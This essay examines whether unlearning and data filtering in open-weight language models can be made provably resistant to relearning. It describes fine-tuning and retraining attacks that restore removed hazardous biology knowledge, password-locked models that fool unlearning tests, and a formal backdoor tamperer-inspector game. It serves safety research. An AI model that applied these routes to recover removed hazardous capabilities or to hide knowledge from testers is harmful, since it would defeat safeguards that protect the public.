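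Distilling into a random network takes nearly as much compute as training a new one, so the team also tried partly damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also slowed relearning of WMDP on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with two billion weights, but lowered general knowledge scores by about five points. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

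*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, written by one of the team, argues that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be impossible after training, because a network does not store each capability separately. On this view, a developer has to either avoid teaching the capability or damage the network enough to destroy the structure that supports it. The experiments fit this view but do not prove it, since they tested only a few methods on mostly small models.

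Even if the skill were removed completely, an attacker would need only as much data and compute as it takes to learn it for the first time. The bilingual model learned Korean from a billion tokens by ordinary gradient descent, so anyone with similar data can do the same. The experiment does not make Korean hard to learn in the sense of the lower bounds for parities.

A model with relevant general knowledge can also learn a skill quickly the first time. In their BERT-Tiny experiments, Rosati and colleagues measured how long three kinds of network took to learn to sort certain news articles by topic. A pretrained model never trained on this task needed about 75 steps. One that had learned the task and then unlearned it needed about 250, and a network with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000. The comparison is not exact, because the pretrained model was worse at the topics the unlearned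 model had kept. But it shows that a model without a skill can learn it faster than one that has unlearned it.

### Upper bounds from attacks

The filtered model recovered in 126 steps, which is an upper bound on its recovery time for that test and data. The failed runs, one of 510 steps at a lower learning rate and a longer one on scientific documents, don't establish a lower bound. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks and expect that other attacks could extract more.

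A failed attack is more informative when more settings have been tried. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials with different settings for every pair of attack and model, whereas the February comparison tried at most five learning rates per model with a single optimiser. Even 40 trials cover a tiny part of what an attacker could try. *TamperBench* also counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, some attacked models looked dangerous because they complied with harmful requests, but were too damaged to give much practical help.

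The upper bounds show how little training a model needs to reach a given score on WMDP-bio, but not how little it needs to become useful to someone building a weapon. An average over many questions can also hide plateaus. If a model learned each fact suddenly but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. The four in ten questions that a model scoring 60% gets wrong might depend on knowledge that is much harder to acquire.

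An experimenter looking for that kind of hardness would have to vary the difficulty of the task and measure how the computation needed to learn it grows. Researchers can do this with parities by adding input bits or hidden positions. None of these studies did it for biology, for example by comparing single facts with procedures that combine many of them. A steep rise would be a reason to look further, but a better attack could still remove it, as training data that show the intermediate steps do for parities.

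## Does the hardness transfer to real capabilities?

There is a general reason to expect no such steep rise for biology. Models learned the subject in the first place, by gradient descent on text that other people can also collect. The case against carrying hardness results over to a hazardous capability has five premises:

1. Someone has already trained a model to have the capability, at some cost $T_0$.
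2. The attacker can get data about as good as the data behind that training.
3. The attacker can throw away the released weights.
4. The capability is one documented target that has much in common with permitted science, unlike the random targets in the hardness theorems.
5. The attacker can do harm with only part of the capability.

If the first three premises hold, no safeguard can make an attack take more than about $T_0$. The other two suggest that an attack would take much less. This argument is an inference from the theorems and experiments above, not a published theorem, and several of its premises have exceptions.

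### The cost of starting over

An attacker with enough compute can discard the released weights and repeat the original training with the hazardous data included. A certificate must hold for every attack in its family, so if the family includes this one, the certificate cannot guarantee that an attack needs more than $T_0$, the compute required for this retraining.

That rules out the kind of lower bound that makes cryptography strong. A single model's training compute has no growth rate, so consider a series of models of increasing size $n$. If ordinary training gives them the capability in about $n^2$ operations, an attacker can repeat that training, so a lower bound of $2^{n/10}$ on the attack would be false for large $n$. This argument doesn't apply to pseudorandom functions (PRFs), because whoever builds the network knows the key and never has to learn the function from examples.

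*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Turan and colleagues, 2024) has a similar limit in its definition of a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets a company recognise its own classifier in someone else's product. A thief should be unable to remove the watermark, but the test for it must also clear anyone who trained a separate classifier honestly. A thief with enough time to train a new classifier can pass the test that way, so the guarantee can cover only thieves with less time. Rosati and colleagues (February 2026) likewise exclude attackers who have the resources to train from scratch or to distil the model into another network.

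Training one of the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours, and the 10,000-step attack took 34. Even a perfect safeguard could make that attack take at most about 460 times as much compute, because an attacker could instead train a model from scratch. A cipher whose key an attacker could find in 460 trials would have a key of less than nine bits.

A safeguard on a larger model could take more compute to remove. Suppose training took $10^{25}$ operations, or nearly seven million hours on the data-centre chip in the earlier example. That is 2.5 million times the compute needed for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-weight model. A safeguard that forced attackers to use as much compute as the original training would stop most of them, although a factor of 2.5 million corresponds to a key of only about 21 bits.

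Attackers may also have an easier option than training from scratch. If another developer has released a model of similar ability without the safeguard, they can fine-tune that one. The safeguard's protection is then limited by the difficulty of the easiest route to the capability, which can fall whenever someone releases an unprotected model.

### Data that the attacker lacks

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. O'Brien and colleagues think data is more likely to be the bottleneck, and suggest that a good dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help. Casper and colleagues find it unclear how much of an obstacle collecting the data is. Compute is hardly an obstacle, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

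Secret data would be a clear exception, because outsiders could not repeat training that used a laboratory's unpublished measurements. But the developer can leave those measurements out of the released model, and their secrecy protects them without any theorem about learning. This works only if the model cannot infer the missing information from other data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models pieced together general knowledge from scattered information, and they leave open whether unsafe capabilities could arise this way from filtered data.

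A capability may also depend on a result that took a lot of work to find, such as one working compound among a billion candidates. Once someone publishes the compound, a model can learn its name from a few examples. Until then, an attacker has to repeat the search. This can be a serious obstacle, but if the attacker uses the same methods as the original finder, the search takes no more work on average.

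Cryptographers can make an attacker do vastly more work than they do because they choose the answer first. Drawing a random key takes almost no work, while finding it by trial is infeasible. But nobody chose the facts of virology and then built a hard problem around them.

Missing knowledge can also become easier to rediscover. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) distinguishes information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a model could probably work out given enough thinking time. Roger sees value in removing both kinds from early transformative systems, but expects the approach to fail for superintelligent ones. A gap in a released model's knowledge may therefore offer less protection once an attacker can use a better reasoner to fill it.

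### One documented target

The hardness theorems draw a target at random from a huge family, usually with uniform or Gaussian inputs. Both choices matter, and a small calculation shows how much depends on the inputs. For a parity with 20 hidden positions among 100 uniform bits, a statistical-query learner needs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ queries at a tolerance of 0.001. Now suppose that each bit is independently 0 with probability 0.9. With zeros written as $+1$ and ones as $-1$, each bit averages 0.8. The average product of the label and bit $i$ is

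$$0.8^{19} \approx 0.0144 \ \text{ if } i \text{ is hidden}, \qquad 0.8^{21} \approx 0.0092 \ \text{ if it is not.}$$

A learner can tell these values apart at the same tolerance, so 100 queries reveal the whole hidden set. The function is the same, but the lopsided inputs create a correlation that the learner can use. Scientific text is also far from uniform, so a developer would need a new hardness proof for it.

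The target is also fixed and documented. Textbooks supply many of the intermediate steps, and a model trained on permitted science already has much of the background.

Results from filtering are consistent with this. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic. One likely reason is that neighbouring material contains most of what a model needs to learn the niche topic. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate capabilities as closely connected as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. A capability with little connection to permitted science would be easier to filter out, and perhaps slower to relearn, but the limit of $T_0$ would still apply.

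### Facts and skills

Hardness theorems concern predictions on inputs that the learner has not seen. In the proof for PRFs, a learner can repeat labels from its training data, but this hardly helps because there are $2^n$ possible inputs. But an attacker who has a list of 10,000 facts can train the model on all of them, so it never has to generalise.

The compute needed to memorise isolated facts grows roughly in proportion to their number. Suppose each fact takes 100 tokens to state and must appear 100 times in training. Ten thousand facts then require 100 million training tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or a little over three hours on one chip.

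Deeb and Roger used independent facts to test whether unlearning removes information. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on the others. If the facts are independent, accuracy on the second group can rise only because the information was still in the weights. In the original experiments, no technique came close to halving the accuracy that retraining recovered.

One of their four data sets consisted of random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. Some names in it appeared more than once, with different dates. With a corrected version, retraining no longer recovered the birthdays, so unlearning appeared to have removed them. The other three sets, which tested knowledge from pretraining, gave the same result as before. Roger therefore warns that tests on invented facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

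The birthdays illustrate the protection that removal can give. A random day of the year carries about 8.5 bits, and knowing other people's birthdays does not help predict it. After successful removal, the attacker has to supply every missing date. More computation cannot recover dates the model no longer contains, so a hardness theorem adds nothing. An attacker who already has the dates learns nothing new by training the model on them, though the model may make them easier to search or combine.

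A skill is more dangerous than a fact because it applies to new cases. Roger suggests that developers could remove many skills by removing the information those skills depend on, such as the syntax of a programming language. One reader replied that models seem to use different circuits for skills than for random facts, so removing skills might work differently from removing facts.

A skill that a model learned from examples is a poor candidate for a proof that relearning is hard. If the model can apply the skill to new cases, the examples contain enough structure for gradient descent to find, and an attacker with similar examples can use the same structure. A skill that no one could learn from examples would be a better candidate, but the original model must then have acquired it another way, such as from a designer who built it in.

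### When partial success is enough

Some hardness theorems, such as the one for PRFs, rule out doing even slightly better than guessing, while others allow a useful approximation.

The accuracy an attacker needs depends on the task. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole procedure right only about 0.6% of the time. But if the attacker can check each step and retry failures, with each attempt independent, getting all ten steps right takes about 17 attempts on average. A certificate that keeps accuracy below 60% could therefore matter a great deal when the attacker can't check and retry steps, and very little when they can.

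Filtered models can also make up for missing knowledge by using passages in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a filtered model with a search tool may add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. But experts usually search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models with knowledge of a field likewise search better than those without it. If they do, removing the knowledge still hinders an attacker who has a search engine.

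So the fifth premise holds for only some harms. The developer has to choose a certificate's threshold by studying the harm, because the learning problem does not determine that threshold.

### A masked copy of the answers

A constructed example shows how a safeguard can have perfect cryptography and still fail to prevent relearning. A developer has a list of questions $x$ and answers $a(x)$, written as strings of bits. The developer draws a secret key $k$ for a PRF whose outputs are as long as the answers, and trains the model to give

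$$c(x) = a(x) \oplus F_k(x).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.

| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| Answer $a(x)$ | 1011 |
| Mask $F_k(x)$ | 0110 |
| Model's output $c(x)$ | 1101 |

Anyone with the key can compute the mask and apply it again to get 1011. The developer trains only on the masked strings and leaves the key out of the release. If the masks were truly random, the masked strings would contain no information about the answers. An efficient algorithm that learned anything about the answers from the weights would therefore distinguish the PRF from a random function, which PRF security rules out.

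This is a real reduction that covers every efficient attacker who tries to read the stored answers, even if some answers leak. An attacker who knows the answers to 1,000 questions can compute the masks for those questions, but those masks do not help predict the next one.

An attacker who has outside examples of the form $(x, a(x))$, from a textbook for instance, can ignore the key and the mask and train the model on those examples. The loss compares the model's output with $a(x)$, so the target depends on neither the key nor the mask. For this attacker, the stored strings are just random-looking outputs to overwrite, so relearning should take about as long as if the developer had left out the answers and trained the model on random strings instead.

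The masked function is hard to learn, but the capability is not. The mask protects against outside data no better than filtering does, though it lets a developer give approved users the key later.

It would also make the result of Deeb and Roger's test misleading, because retraining on some answers would not reveal the others, even though the weights still held all of them. A comment under Roger's post raises a similar worry about a model that recalls hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. The tester would conclude that the information was gone, but anyone with the password could still get it.

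### What a valid reduction would need

To prove that relearning is hard, a developer would have to turn any successful attack into a solver for a hard problem. Let $z$ be a random instance of that problem, such as a set of noisy equations with an unknown secret. The reduction would have to:

1. use $z$ to make released weights $\theta$ and attack data $S$, without knowing the solution;
2. run the attack on $\theta$ and $S$;
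3. read the solution to $z$ from the retrained model.

The weights and data given to the attack would have to closely resemble a real release and a real training set, since otherwise the attack might work in practice but fail inside the proof. The first and third steps would also have to take little computation, so that the solver uses about as much as the attack.

The developer can put a hard instance $z$ in the weights, as the masked answers do, but does not control the attacker's data, which in practice are papers and textbooks unrelated to $z$. If an attacker ignores $\theta$ and trains on this material using $T_0$ compute, the resulting model contains no information about $z$. If the third step could use that model to solve $z$, anyone could train the same model and solve $z$ with about $T_0$ compute. A valid reduction can therefore only cover attacks that use less than $T_0$ compute,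 unless the supposedly hard problem can be solved with that much compute anyway.

Below $T_0$, the reduction would have to show that an attacker cannot combine the general knowledge in $\theta$ with the outside data. None of the theorems above shows this for a capability that the outside data describe openly.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show what a formal link between learnability and security can look like. They study a game between a tamperer and an inspector:

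1. The tamperer chooses an input distribution and a function $f$ from a stated class.
2. Chance selects an input $x^*$, the trigger.
3. The tamperer chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The inspector receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the tamperer could choose it freely, the original and altered functions could play symmetrical roles, and no inspector could tell which was which.

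Christiano and colleagues prove that if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, an efficient inspector can win whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The inspector labels random inputs using the function it received, learns a predictor from them and predicts the label of the suspicious input. Because $f$ and $f^*$ rarely disagree, a modest sample will probably miss the altered inputs. The inspector repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's output.

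The converse, that a class of functions that is easy to defend is also easy to learn, is false. In a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function, there is a class that is hard to learn but easy to defend. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the tamperer has no close copy to substitute. Hardness of learning therefore does not by itself determine who wins a security game.

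If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the tamperer wins for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The original function is an obfuscated PRF. The altered one contains the wrong answer for the trigger and a punctured key, which computes the PRF on every other input. Without the full key, the correct answer at the trigger looks like a random bit, so the inspector cannot tell that the stored answer is wrong.

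Christiano and colleagues point out that an inspector with the full key could easily detect the trigger. In their game, the tamperer builds the function and keeps the key, and the inspector's labels come from the function itself. A relearning attack instead uses correct labels from outside the function, and for published science these labels play much the same role as the missing key.

### Weaker guarantees

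A guarantee could still be useful within the limit of $T_0$. Suppose a developer could prove that every attack takes at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The 10,000-step run that took one chip under three hours would take about 12 days. An attacker with 1,000 chips could finish in about 17 minutes if the work divided evenly among them, so the guarantee would mainly protect against attackers with little hardware.

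Proving such a fixed factor for every algorithm may be harder than it sounds. Standard cryptographic assumptions separate polynomial from superpolynomial time, but here both costs are polynomial. Many proofs of exact polynomial costs relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is false, because it implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic and OpenAI disproved in October 2026 with their algorithms for 3-SAT.

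The developer could instead seek a guarantee that depends on the starting weights, which has precedents in the theory of random networks. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proves that noisy gradient descent will not learn a target function in polynomial time if the network has no noticeable correlation with the function at the start. The result applies to fully connected networks with independent random initial weights. The proof uses the symmetry of these weights to turn one fixed target into a class of targets.

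Abbe and colleagues use a related measure, gradient alignment, which also covers other losses. They show that, under certain conditions, a small alignment at the start of training prevents a network with a linear output layer from learning when it is trained with noisy gradients and the correlation loss.

These theorems do not show how a developer could release weights that are badly aligned with virology but still useful for everything else. They rely on random initial weights, and training on ordinary science destroys that randomness and may create the correlations the developer wants to avoid. Even the strongly filtered model scored above chance on biology questions that had no known shortcuts. Some of that margin may come from clues in the wording, but it suggests that the model started with some useful correlation.

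The attacker can also change the starting weights by rescaling some of them or replacing a few layers with random ones. A guarantee would have to cover every starting point the attacker can reach with little compute. For capabilities that people can learn from public data, the most realistic goal for a hardness theorem seems to be a guarantee against a restricted set of attacks that use up to a modest multiple of the usual compute.

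### What developers can still do

Filtering remains useful without a proof, especially when good attack data are scarce. The pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the model's training compute. But results vary, and Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

Developers can also test a model by attacking it before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this with fine-tuning attacks. They also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model and change its safeguards while they can still withdraw it.

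Some intermediate forms of release keep part of the system out of the user's hands:

- In split deployment, users run some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Communication slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the private layers or train a substitute for them.
- Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips. It requires specialised secure hardware, which smaller developers may be unable to afford.
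- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, so a model with 8 billion is more than a hundred times too large for most of them.

Rosati and colleagues also suggest work on functional encryption, in which a key reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted data. Unlike public science, these methods give cryptography a secret to protect. But users can no longer run the full model independently, so Casper and colleagues treat split deployment, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption as possible steps before an open-weight release, rather than as open-weight release in the usual sense.

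For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement. The developer filters hazardous knowledge out of the training data and keeps it in a separate database, which the model can access only when serving a trusted user.
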